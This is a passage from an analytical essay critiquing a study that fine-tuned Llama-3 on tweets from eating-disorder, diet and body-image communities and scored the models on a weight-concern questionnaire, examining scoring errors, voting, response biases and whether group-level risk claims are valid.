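| Keto and diet | 50 | 50 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 25 | 25 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Body image | 25 | 0 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 15.0 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 | 13.3 |
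| Anti-eating disorder | 0 | 50 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 |

Surprisingly, the model's most common answer was that it worried less than other people, even though one tweet in the pro-eating-disorder training set describes being skinny as almost the only thing the writer wants. A member might sincerely give this answer if she compared herself with other members, but the question is about "other people your age", and the model has no age.

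Two models scored 13.3 from different answers. The healthy lifestyle model chose the lowest option on four questions, so its whole score comes from answering that weight is more important than most things. That answer also makes C2 true. The anti-eating-disorder model got the same total by answering that it was moderately afraid of gaining weight and had dieted about a year ago.

Chu and colleagues list C3 as false for the anti-eating-disorder model, but a model that is "moderately afraid" meets C3 by definition. The published average supports "moderately afraid", because an answer of "slightly afraid" would have made the model's score 8.3 instead of 13.3. C3 should therefore be true.

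C4 is harder to check because the criterion counts "yes" answers, while SWED asks how many times the respondent did each thing, and the published answers are the letters a, b and c, with no key. The keto, body image and healthy lifestyle models all answered a, a, b, b, but Chu and colleagues list C4 as true for the keto model and false for the other two. If each letter has the same meaning throughout, the results for the five models other than keto fit only one reading, in which a and c mean yes and b means no. On that reading, the keto model reported two behaviors and did not meet the criterion.

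With both corrections, the pro-eating-disorder model still has the highest average and meets all three yes-or-no criteria. The keto model meets two, the body image model none, and the others one each. The anti-eating-disorder model no longer has the clearest low-risk result. The contrast between a dangerous keto community and a healthy lifestyle community also weakens, because their models gave identical answers about behavior.

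The order of the four lowest averages means little. They lie within 3.4 points of each other, and changing one answer by one step moves an average by 3.3 points on the dieting question, 5 on a question with five options, and 6.7 on the importance question.

### Comparing 45.0 with the cut-off

Chu and colleagues treated a higher WCS score as a sign of greater risk but did not apply a cut-off. When people take the WCS, researchers often count a score of 47 or more as high risk. Radunz, Jabs and colleagues (2026), in *The weight concerns scale in Australian adolescents*, write that many studies support this cut-off. They cite, for example, *Who is really at risk?* (2011), in which Jacobi, Fittig and colleagues followed 236 college-age women, all already at high risk, for three years. Other researchers use 52, and *Depression, Anxiety and Eating Disorder-Related Impairment* counts only scores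 above 57 as elevated.

The model trained on tweets from the pro-eating-disorder community scored 45.0, which is below all of these. None of the six models counts as high risk by the WCS alone. Chu and colleagues' description of the pro-eating-disorder and keto communities as high risk therefore depends on the yes-or-no criteria.

However, if the pro-eating-disorder model had chosen one option higher on any of the five questions, its score would have been between 48.3 and 51.7, above the most common cut-off. The score is so coarse that a two-point difference is weak evidence either way.

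The pro-eating-disorder model scored 5.3 points above the average for girls in a study by Radunz and colleagues, who gave the WCS to students aged 12 to 17 at five Australian secondary schools. In the final sample of 1,022 students, girls averaged 39.7, with a standard deviation of 27.9, and boys averaged 23.3. The model's score was about a fifth of a standard deviation above the girls' average. The four lowest-scoring models scored below the boys' average.

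The model scored higher than the girls only because of the question about the importance of weight. Converted to the same scale, the girls' average on that question was about 35, compared with the model's 66.7. On the other four questions together, the girls averaged 41.0 and the model 39.6, so without the importance question, a model of a pro-eating-disorder community would look slightly less concerned about weight than ordinary schoolgirls.

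It is also not unusual for these girls to meet C3. Their average answer on fear of gaining weight was 2.57, where 2 is "slightly afraid" and 5 is "terrified". For that average, nearly one in five girls must have been at least moderately afraid, and the true share was probably larger. The questions differed a little from SWED's, because they specified a gain of 1.5 kilograms and had the girls compare their worry with that of people of the same gender and age.

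It is also unclear which human average is the right comparison. Radunz and colleagues found that the WCS worked differently for boys and girls, and for students from richer and poorer areas, so the same score may represent different levels of concern. They had no diagnostic interviews, so they could not determine how well a cut-off of 47 identifies eating disorders in adolescents. A Twitter community can mix teenagers with adults and men with women in unknown proportions, and its model produces one score for all of them.

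### What a majority vote discards

Chu and colleagues call their rule a majority vote, but an answer can win without a majority. On a question with five options, 11 of the 50 replies are enough if the others split 10, 10, 10 and 9. On the dieting question, which has seven options, 8 can be enough. The published letters don't show whether an answer won by one reply or unanimously.

A large minority of replies can therefore have no effect on the score. Suppose that 30 replies are "not afraid" and 20 are "terrified". The vote gives an item score of 0, the same as if all 50 replies were "not afraid". Averaging the replies would give 40, and a researcher could also report that 40% of them indicated at least moderate fear.

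This matters for screening because people with a disorder are usually a minority. Radunz and colleagues cite a survey in which 32.9% of Australian adolescent girls reported symptoms that fit an eating disorder. If all the girls surveyed voted on whether they had a disorder, the result would be "no", as it would for any behavior that fewer than half of them reported.

A vote can also turn a trivial difference in probability into a large difference in score. If a model gives "not afraid" a probability of 52% and "moderately afraid" 48%, the less likely answer will win about a third of the time in fifty draws. The WCS score would then be 10 points higher, even though the model had not changed. Llama-3 is an open model, so researchers could avoid this problem by reading the probability of each letter directly.

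Voting also complicates the comparison with human averages. The Australian boys' answers cluster at the low end of several questions. If the lowest option was the most common on all five questions, a vote would give the boys a score of 0, even though their average was 23.3. Voting may also partly explain the low scores of four of the models. To compare a model with people fairly, researchers would need to score both in the same way.

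Combining separate votes creates a different problem, because the result may describe nobody. Consider a community of three members, each of whom has engaged in two of SWED's four weight-control behaviors:

| | Vomited | Used diuretics or laxatives | Exercised excessively | Fasted | Number of behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 |
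| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |

Vomiting, diuretics or laxatives, and excessive exercise each get a "yes" by two votes to one. The community therefore meets C4, which requires at least three behaviors, although no member does. Conversely, if 40% of a community's members had engaged in all four behaviors and the other 60% in none, every vote would be "no", and the community would not meet C4 even though 40% of its members did.

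Keeping the distribution of answers solves only part of the problem. To find the average WCS score, it is enough to know how often each option was chosen:

average item score = sum over all options of (share of replies × option's score)

The average WCS score is then the mean of the five item averages. But very different groups can have the same average. If half the members score 90 and half score 0, the average is 45 and half the group is above the cut-off. If everyone scores 45, the average is also 45, but nobody is above the cut-off.

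To find the share of respondents who meet C4, a researcher must know which answers belong together. Separate percentages only set limits. Suppose that nobody reports fasting, and that shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ of respondents report the other three behaviors. The share who report all three, and so meet C4, must satisfy:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2) ≤ share meeting C4 ≤ smallest of p₁, p₂ and p₃

In the three-member example, each behavior has a share of two thirds, so the share of members who meet C4 could be anywhere from 0 to two thirds. If each behavior had a share of 90%, between 70% and 90% of members would meet C4. Published percentages would therefore sometimes be enough to answer the question, but the winning letters never are.

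It would be better to have the model answer the whole questionnaire in each run, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. The researchers could then score each run separately and report the distribution of WCS scores and the percentage of runs that met C4. In the three-member example, that percentage would correctly be 0%.

### Questions about events

Two of the six scored questions ask about past events, namely the respondent's last diet and her weight-control behaviors over the past three months. A person may answer falsely because she forgot how often she fasted or wants to hide that she vomited, but an interviewer could ask follow-up questions, and someone close to her might know. A model has never dieted, fasted or vomited, so its answers can't be checked against any event.

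The training tweets span six months, but the models learned from their text without the dates, so "the past 3 months" does not refer to any particular period. None of the pro-eating-disorder model's training tweets mentions purging, so its answers about vomiting and laxatives may come from Llama-3's original training, and they do not show how many members vomited.

Low-risk answers are ambiguous too. "I have never been on a diet" is true of every language model, and it was the most common answer from the keto, healthy lifestyle and weight-loss-drug models. The answer could come from the community's tweets or from the model's general training as an assistant with no body. It is also the first option in the list, and some models may favor the first option regardless of the question.

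This answer from the keto model is hard to reconcile with its community, because GPT-4's summary of the community's tweets mentions personal testimonials about the benefits of keto, and people who write those have presumably tried the diet. Some may regard keto as a permanent way of eating rather than a diet, but we can't tell from the model's replies whether that explains the result. If the model's most common answer had been "I'm on a diet now", its WCS score would have been 53.3, above both the cut-off of 47 and the pro-eating-disorder model's score. The ranking of the two communities that most worried Chu and colleagues therefore depends on one doubtful answer.

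### The same results in two versions

Chu and colleagues reported identical screening results in both versions of the study, with the same six averages and the same eighteen true-or-false results, including the two that conflict with the published letters. Yet between versions they changed both the training instructions and the tests of resemblance.

The two versions also describe different prompts for the questionnaire. The later version's prompt contains only the question and an instruction about the form of the reply. The earlier version's prompt first assigns the model to a community, and the printed example reads "You're now part of the Eating Disorder." The earlier procedure therefore combined fine-tuning with a persona prompt. Llama-3 without fine-tuning might also give high-risk answers after such a sentence, because its pretraining already covered eating disorders.

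The researchers seem to have carried the table over from the earlier version rather than repeated the screening with the new models and prompt. Repeating it could produce the same results, since a vote hides small changes, but all six models would have to match and the two apparent errors would have to recur. If the table was carried over, the later tests of how well the models write like their communities concern different models from the ones that answered SWED. The community's name in the prompt may also account for some of the differences in risk. Running SWED on the later models, with and without the name, would show how much.

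## What else shapes a model's answers

If a score describes a community, it should change when researchers train the model on a different community's posts, but very little when they reverse the answer options, reword a question or repeat the training. Language models' scores often change more than they should in these last three cases. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary models, with no persona in the prompt and no training on posts, so it shows the tendencies a model has before it is aligned to a community. One study of a model trained on Reddit posts suggests that at least some of these tendencies remain after training.

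### Option order and labels

A person taking a multiple-choice questionnaire picks an answer and then marks its letter. A language model computes a probability for each letter, and some letters are more probable than others whatever they stand for. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured this with 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. They put the questions to 43 models and rearranged the answers so that each one appeared beside each letter equally often. A model that responded only to meaning would then choose "A" half the time when there are two options and a quarter of the time when there are four. The researchers called the departure from this A-bias:

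A-bias = (probability of choosing "A", averaged over all orders) − (1 ÷ number of options)

Every model showed substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in small models. Averaging the answers over all orders of the options removes the bias. After this averaging, the answers of base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions, were spread almost evenly over the options. This was true both for the question about sex, where people do split about evenly, and for the question about having given birth in the past year, where most people answer no. The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to real people, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

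This partly explains why Santurkar and colleagues found that models represented people over 65 and widowed people so poorly. A model that spreads its answers evenly will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, of the age and marital-status groups polled, those two were the furthest from an even split.

A model that chose answers at random would average 50 on each of the five questions in the Weight Concerns Scale, so its expected score would be 50. That is a worrying result, above the common cut-off of 47 and higher than any model scored in the eating disorder study. A score near the middle of the scale may therefore contain no information about a community.

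Chu and colleagues report only one order of options, which runs from least to most concern on all five questions. None of the thirty winning answers came after "c", although the questions have between four and seven options. The pro-eating-disorder model chose "c" on four of the five. A model that always answered "c" would score 50.0 and meet both C2 and C3, so a habit of choosing "c" would produce results much like those of a high-risk community. The healthy lifestyle model chose "a" on four of the five, and a model that always did so would score 0. The tweets may still explain these choices, but we can't tell from answers collected in a single order.

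Later studies also found order effects, though not always in the same direction. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine models on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. All nine favored the last answer option, to varying degrees, and the larger models were generally more robust to changes in the prompt.

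Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a community-aligned model in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. They used OpinionGPT, a small model that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts, separately for each group, such as Germans, women and conservatives. Reversing the order of the options on World Values Survey questions moved its average answer by 0.13 to 0.30 of the scale's length, depending on the group. When they instead prompted the same underlying model with personas, the shift was 0.17 to 0.23. On the Weight Concerns Scale, a shift of 0.20 would be 20 points. Williams and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the base model, and suggest that its small size may be one reason the effect was so strong.

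Option order affects some current models much less. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, reports that reversing fixed response options changed average scores by only 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Order effects were also mostly small in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which is not a questionnaire study. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which leaned toward the last option by up to 23 percentage points in a yes-or-no format and toward the first by 16 points when it restated its answer freely. Researchers therefore can't assume that a particular model is free of order effects or predict which option it will favor.

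### Answers that lean one way

Changing the order of the options reveals a preference for a position or a letter. A model may also lean toward high or low answers in general, whatever the question. Psychologists detect this in people with reverse-keyed items, where a high answer indicates less of the trait. "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism, for example, and "I keep my cool" counts against it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each answer as:

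answer = midpoint + k × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

Here k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Suppose a respondent answers 4 out of 5 to both statements. The trait shifts the two answers in opposite directions, while the bias shifts them in the same direction. The best estimate is therefore a neuroticism of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. Answers of 4 and 2 would suggest a neuroticism of 4 and no bias.

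The researchers gave a 300-item personality test to 56 models and compared their answers with those of almost 21,000 people. People who scored high on the ordinary neuroticism items tended to score low on the reverse-keyed ones, with a correlation of −0.82. Across the models, the correlation was +0.68. Depending on the trait, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people. The bias was weaker but still present in proprietary models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

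Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, reached 0.85 to 0.96 for the models' answers. Psychologists usually take such values as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, agreement among the answers fell to about zero.

On all five questions in the Weight Concerns Scale, a higher option means more concern about weight, so a bias toward higher options raises the score just as real concern would. Choosing one option higher on every question would raise a model's score by 25 points, while the published gap between the pro-eating-disorder and keto models is 11.7 points. Meyer and colleagues did not test models trained on posts. The bias may be smaller in those models, but scores on this scale can't be used to check.

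### Socially desirable answers

People often answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good, and models can do the same. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a 100-item personality test and varied how many questions appeared in each prompt. When GPT-4 received 20 questions at once instead of one, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, and its scores on four generally admired traits rose. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, which is very large. For Llama 3, the shift between one question and ten was 0.98 standard deviations.

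This probably happens because models can recognize a batch of questions as a test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 received only one question, telling it that it was taking such a survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five questions did.

Chu and colleagues asked each question separately, which produced the least bias in these experiments. Putting the whole questionnaire in one prompt would show which answers belong together, but it could also make the answers more socially desirable. Researchers would need to try both. Asking questions separately may not do much to prevent this bias, since a question about vomiting to control weight is fairly recognizable by itself.

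More recent models still show signs of the problem. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time, and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' scores. To interpret it, they had people rate 289 of the items. Models at one end were more willing to endorse statements about feelings and inner life, and those at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. The ratings explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were linked to the dimension, so this interpretation is partial.

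Several SWED questions touch on both tendencies. Saying "I am terrified of gaining weight" means claiming a feeling that most people would consider undesirable. A model could give a low-risk answer because its training discourages it from claiming to have feelings, even if the community's tweets often express fear. The effect of social desirability is harder to predict in a model of a pro-eating-disorder community, where members may admire things that outsiders find alarming.

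Reverse-keyed items only partly correct for social desirability bias. The socially desirable response is to disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", which is also how someone low in neuroticism would answer. However, Salecha and colleagues found that reversing every item cut GPT-4's shift toward desirable answers by about half. Paraphrasing the items made little difference.

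### Wording and model versions

A model's answers can depend on the wording of the prompt and on when it is run. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate their feelings toward 11 social and political groups. The averages came close to those in the American National Election Study, but minor changes in the prompt's wording altered the distribution of answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period.

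Models are still sensitive to wording. Paraphrasing the questions changed the answers of every model that Rupprecht and colleagues tested, including the larger models that were more robust to other changes. Related models can also differ widely. On the dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found, the 50 models scored from −10.3 to 8.1. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, a gap of almost two thirds of the range between two models from the same company and generation.

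Researchers who use an open model such as Llama-3 can avoid unannounced changes to it by keeping a copy. But if they later train a newer model on the same community, a change in the score may come from the new model rather than from a change in the community.

A model's answers also depend on how researchers extract them. Reading the probability of each answer letter would preserve information that a majority vote discards. However, *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the most probable first word or letter often differs from the answer a model gives when it can write freely. Researchers would be safer collecting both and checking that they agree.

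### Safety training

Companies train their chatbots to respond carefully to questions about self-harm and eating disorders, which could affect a screening score. The model might refuse to answer, leaving a gap in the data. If 30 of 50 replies were refusals, for example, the most common answer would come from the other 20. Chu and colleagues do not report how many replies, if any, were unusable. The model might also choose a milder option, which is harder to notice than a refusal.

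The closest evidence on softened answers concerns social prejudice rather than eating. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave people and eleven models short descriptions of fictional people and asked for judgments, such as how socially close they could imagine being to the person described. On that task, the human participants reacted most negatively to unemployed people, whereas an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated them most positively. Across the study, such reversals were particularly strong in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that they come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Refusals were rare, so counting them would have missed most of the effect.

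People usually answer more candidly when a question describes a fictional person, because the description hides what the researchers are studying. Weeber and colleagues did not find this benefit in models, and suggest that explicitly mentioning a disadvantaged group is enough to trigger the response they were trained to give. Explicitly mentioning laxatives or fasting might do the same, but that needs testing. Training on a community's tweets may weaken this effect. The models trained this way evidently did write harmful tweets, but a model can do that and still choose cautious answers on a questionnaire.

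### Questionnaires the model has already seen

Psychologists publish their questionnaires, often with the scoring rules and typical results, and language models train on much of that text. A model can therefore associate "terrified of gaining" with an eating disorder without having learned anything about a particular community. It might reproduce a textbook description of a patient when asked to answer as a member of a pro-eating-disorder group. Hullman and colleagues list memorization among the main problems with treating simulated answers as equivalent to human ones.

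How much this affects SWED is unknown. The personality tests that models easily recognize are far more common online than SWED, and Salecha and colleagues suspect that less familiar questionnaires would produce less bias. But familiarity may also reduce some kinds of bias. Meyer and colleagues found less directional bias on personality tests than on measures of risk-taking, and suggest that models may have seen more personality tests in training. Questions about weight that were written after the model's training ended would be a stronger test than paraphrased items, which the model may still recognize.

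### Why training on posts may not remove these habits

In the eating disorder study, the tweets contain no multiple-choice answers. The most similar training examples came from Alpaca, the general instruction set that made up most of each model's training data. Alpaca's Stanford developers had generated its answers with text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. So every community's model learned from the same assistant's answers while learning to write like the community.

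A habit shared by all six models can still affect how the communities rank if it is stronger in some models than in others. In OpinionGPT, the groups shared a base model, yet reversing the options moved the average answer more than twice as far for some groups as for others. The mixture of training data also differed between the communities here. The body image and anti-eating-disorder models had the fewest tweets relative to Alpaca examples, which may have kept their answers closer to those of a general assistant. Both had low scores, but so did two models with the full 10,000 tweets, so the mixture cannot fully explain the low scores.

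### Separating the community from the model

Researchers could test for most of these influences with a few additional runs. Chu and colleagues compared six communities and drew fifty replies per question, which reduces the effect of random variation in a single model's replies. They report none of the following controls for the questionnaire:

| Control | What it would show | Use in the eating disorder study |
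|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | Answers that Llama-3 gives without any tweets | Only for comparing tweets |
| A model trained on an unrelated community | The effect of training on tweets in general | None; all six communities concern weight, diet or body image |
| Shuffled or reversed options | A preference for a letter or position | None |
| Reverse-keyed and reworded questions | A lean toward high or low answers, and sensitivity to phrasing | None |
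| A second base model | Habits specific to Llama-3 | None |
| Repeated training runs | Random variation from training | None |

The first thing to check is how the untuned model answers. If untuned Llama-3 answers "moderately afraid" to the question about gaining three pounds, that would explain why the pro- and anti-eating-disorder models gave the same answer.

Training a model on tweets about football or gardening would help show whether the answers reflect a particular community or the effect of training on tweets in general. Tweets are informal and often in the first person, so training on any of them might make a model more likely to claim human feelings. If the football model also reported being afraid of gaining weight, the same answer from the pro-eating-disorder model would be weak evidence about its community. For a fair comparison, the unrelated community should contribute the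 same number of tweets, chosen by the same filter and mixed with the same Alpaca examples.

Repeated training matters because the fifty replies all come from one trained model. A second training run would present the examples in a different random order and could pair the tweets with different instructions. If five runs on the pro-eating-disorder tweets gave scores of 38, 41, 45, 49 and 52, their standard deviation would be 5.7 points. If the other models varied as much, the difference between single runs of any two models would have a standard deviation of about 8 points. The published gap of 11.7 between the pro-eating-disorder and keto models would then be weak evidence that the two communities differ, and the gap of 1.7 between the body image and anti-eating-disorder models would be no evidence of a difference.

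None of this would take much work or computing time. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that automatically reverses the order of answer options, changes their labels and paraphrases questions. Training one model took about three hours on four GPUs, so five runs for each of the six communities would take about 90 hours. Giving the nine scored items to the untuned Llama-3 requires no training.

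## What a group's score claims and what evidence it needs

Suppose Chu and colleagues ran all of these controls and found that the pro-eating-disorder model still scored near 45 after they reversed the options and repeated the training, while a model trained on football tweets scored far lower. The score would then reflect something about the community's tweets, but we would still need to know what it measures. It could describe the community's members, the way they talk, or only how the community ranks against others.

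### Four claims

A score of 45 on the Weight Concerns Scale (WCS) could support four different claims about a community:

- The prevalence claim is that a particular share of the members are at risk of an eating disorder.
- The typical-member claim is that an ordinary member is about as concerned about weight as a person who scores 45.
- The norm claim is that the community's posts present fasting, extreme thinness and fear of weight gain as normal or admirable.
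- The ranking claim is that a moderator or health worker should look at this community before those with lower scores.

One claim about a community can be true while another is false. A recovery forum may have a high prevalence of eating disorders among its members but healthy norms, with posts that condemn fasting. In another forum, a few ill members may write most of the posts, making the norms look extreme even though the typical member is well. A ranking of groups can still be useful if every score is ten points too high, because the order stays the same.

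Chu and colleagues move between these claims. They present the method as a way to find "at-risk communities prone to psychopathologies", which is a claim about members' health. They conclude that the models reveal communities' "implicit mindsets", which is closer to a claim about norms. They also suggest using the results to help moderators, which requires only a ranking. Their ethics statement discusses "diagnosing psychiatric illness at the community level" and warns that this could falsely diagnose some members. That could happen only if someone applied the community's result to individuals.

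### From posts to a decision

The psychometrician Michael Kane developed argument-based validation to separate such claims. Researchers first write out each inference leading from the answers to the intended conclusion, along with the assumptions behind it, and then test those assumptions. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, advises researchers to concentrate on the most questionable assumptions and treats the final decision as the most important inference.

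For an ordinary questionnaire, the chain starts with a person's answers. For a community-aligned model, it starts earlier, with the posts, and has five links. The posts must represent the members, the model must learn what the posts reveal about them, its answers must match theirs, the scoring must suit the claim, and the score must justify the decision. Each claim needs different evidence:

| Link | Prevalence | Typical member | Norms | Ranking |
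|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts to members | Data on members who never post | Data on members who never post | A fair sample of the community's posts | Samples drawn the same way in every community |
| Members to model | The model reproduces how attitudes combine in individuals | The model reproduces the most common attitudes | Experts find the same attitudes in real and generated posts | Any distortion is similar in every community |
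| Model to answers | A match with the full spread of members' own answers | A match with members' average answers | A match with members' or experts' accounts of what the community approves of | A match with experts' ordering of the communities |
| Answers to score | A cut-off checked against interviews in a similar population | An average, plus evidence that members agree | Questions about the group, not the respondent | Gaps larger than the variation between training runs |
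| Score to decision | Services planned from the estimate meet the actual need | Advice based on the score suits most members | Efforts to change the norms reduce harm | Reviewers find more harm than they would with a simpler method |

Chu and colleagues mostly tested the link from members to model, by checking whether generated tweets resembled real ones. The weakest assumptions behind the prevalence claim are that the posts represent the members and that the model answers as the members would, and the study has no direct evidence for either. The norm claim depends much less on who posts, because people who only read don't express anything. It still requires a fair sample of posts, which the study didn't have because it kept only the 10,000 most predictable tweets.

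A decision based on the scores needs separate evidence. Suppose a health service offers a prevention program to the three communities with the highest scores. Even if the scores are accurate, this choice makes sense only if the program does more good there than elsewhere. A community that celebrates eating disorders could need help most and be the least likely to accept it.

### Combining people into a group

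Workplace researchers have long faced a similar problem, because they use employees' questionnaires to describe whole companies. *Functional Relations Among Constructs in the Same Content Domain at Different Levels* (Chan, 1998) describes several ways individual answers can represent a property of a group, and the evidence each requires.

The simplest kind of group score is additive, meaning it is the sum or average of the members' values, however much the members differ. Prevalence is one example. If 20% of a community is at risk, the prevalence is 20% whether the other members are carefree or nearly at risk.

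A claim about the typical member is different, because an average describes a typical member only if the members are fairly similar. Chan calls this a direct consensus model and recommends checking agreement before using the average. One common index of agreement, for a single question, is:

r_wg = 1 − (variance of the members' answers ÷ variance if the answers were spread evenly over the options)

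Suppose the five options for the question about gaining three pounds are numbered from 1 to 5. Answers spread evenly across the options have a variance of 2. If every member chooses "moderately afraid", the variance is 0 and the index is 1. If half choose "not afraid" and half choose "terrified", the variance is 4 and the index is −1, but the average is still "moderately afraid", an answer that nobody gave. A model's fifty replies can't replace members' answers in this formula.

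Chan also distinguishes a group without consensus, whose answers are scattered, from a group that contains opposing camps. Two peaks in the answers suggest subgroups, which researchers may need to study instead of the whole group. The pro-eating-disorder community could easily contain subgroups, because it combines four clusters of users who post in three languages.

A group's score needs evidence that groups differ from each other, as well as evidence of agreement within them. According to Chan, a lack of variation between groups casts doubt on whether the property belongs to groups of that kind. That doubt applies to the four lowest-scoring eating disorder models, whose averages are nearly equal.

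To measure a group's norms, researchers need to ask members about the group rather than about themselves. Chan compares the statements "I am confident that I can perform this task" and "I am confident that my team can perform this task". Someone can agree with one and disagree with the other, so averaging members' confidence in themselves doesn't measure their confidence in the team. Measuring that requires asking about the team and then checking that members agree. Chan calls this a referent-shift consensus model.

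SWED asks, "How afraid are you of gaining 3 pounds?" A question about norms would be "How afraid are people in this community of gaining 3 pounds?" or "What would people here think of someone who fasted for two days?" A member who is not afraid herself might still report that everyone around her is terrified. The eating disorder study has a basic mismatch because public tweets are best suited to showing a community's norms, while the questionnaire is about an individual's private feelings and behavior.

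Chan describes two more possibilities. Researchers can study the spread of answers itself, for example to measure how strong a norm is. They can also study processes, such as how members of a group come to agree over time. The suggestion that keto communities are a gateway to eating disorders is a claim about a process.

### Validating a questionnaire for groups

Evidence that a questionnaire works for individuals does not automatically show that any of these group measures works. Chen, Mathieu and Bliese (2005), in *A Framework for Conducting Multi-Level Construct Validation*, point out that the usual principles of validation assume a trait exists at only one level, such as the person or the team. They propose a five-step procedure for traits that are meaningful at several levels. Zumbo, Maggino and Forer, in *Validating Subjective Measures*, similarly note that standard measurement models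 are designed to capture differences between individuals, although many surveys collect individual answers solely to draw conclusions about schools, neighborhoods or states.

The Early Development Instrument is one questionnaire of that kind. It covers children's physical health, social competence, emotional maturity, language and thinking, and communication when they start school. Teachers complete it for every child in their class, but *Population-Level Data on Child Development at School Entry* explains that nobody interprets the result for a single child. Schools, districts and communities receive only combined results. In Canada, the instrument's internal consistency is between 0.84 and 0.94, and its reliability over repeated testing is between 0.80 and 0.90.

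Those figures alone would not justify comparing neighborhoods, so Forer and Zumbo (2011), in *Validation of Multilevel Constructs*, examined whether the children's scores could appropriately be combined by classroom and by neighborhood. They also examined the influence of teacher and classroom characteristics. One teacher rates a whole class, so a strict teacher could make the class look less developed than it is. The eating disorder study is somewhat similar, since versions of the same model, Llama-3, answered for all six communities.

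The Early Development Instrument has a record for every child, which lets researchers compare variation within and between classrooms. A community-aligned model produces no records of individual members, so researchers could not do the same analysis on its answers, however many they collected. They would need answers from real members of many communities.

### When a pattern reverses

A pattern among individuals can disappear or even reverse when groups are compared. High WCS scores predict later eating disorders in individuals, but a community with a high average score may not contain more people with a disorder.

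Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* gives the classic demonstration, using the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States, which gave a positive correlation of 0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. But across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate was −0.526. Immigrants presumably tended to settle in states where other people were more literate. Someone with only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more likely than others to be literate.

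Drawing conclusions about individuals from such group figures is now called the ecological fallacy. Robinson explained that a state's totals show how many people were born abroad and how many were illiterate, but not how many were both, so many different combinations fit the same totals. The correlation also depends on how researchers draw the groups. It changed from −0.526 to −0.619 when Robinson used nine large regions instead of states. The boundaries of online communities are even less settled than those of states.

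The same problem arises when researchers reason from individuals to groups. Consider two invented communities of equal size:

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Members with high WCS scores | 80% | 40% |
| High scorers who have a disorder | 10% | 30% |
| Low scorers who have a disorder | 2% | 6% |
| All members who have a disorder | 8.4% | 15.6% |

In both communities, high scorers are five times as likely as low scorers to have a disorder, so the scale works well for individuals. Yet community A has twice as many high scorers as community B and only about half the prevalence. This could happen if something other than weight concern, such as age or a history of illness, made everyone in community B more vulnerable. To use average scores as a guide to prevalence, researchers would have to show that communities with higher average scores also tend to have higher prevalence.

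### The same posts from different members

A community-aligned model adds a further difficulty, because it learns from posts, not from members' scores. Imagine two forums with 1,000 members each. In both, 100 people write all the posts and the other 900 only read. The posts are equally enthusiastic about fasting, and so similar that an expert could not tell which forum a post came from. The readers, however, are different:

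| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Writers with a disorder | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Readers with a disorder | 240 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Prevalence among all members | 30% | 10% |

Models trained on the two sets of posts would get the same score, apart from random variation. The equal scores would correctly describe the forums' norms, because both forums express the same attitudes, but they would be wrong as estimates of how common those attitudes are among the members of at least one forum. A larger model or a better questionnaire could not fix this, because the posts contain no information about how the two memberships differ.

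We can work out how much the posts leave open:

prevalence = (share who write × prevalence among writers) + (share who don't × prevalence among the rest)

In the eating disorder study, at most 11.8% of the pro-eating-disorder community's users can have written a training tweet. Even if clinicians had interviewed all of those users, the prevalence in the whole community could still lie anywhere in a range 88 percentage points wide. The extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires knowledge or assumptions about the users who wrote none of the training tweets, which the model does not provide.

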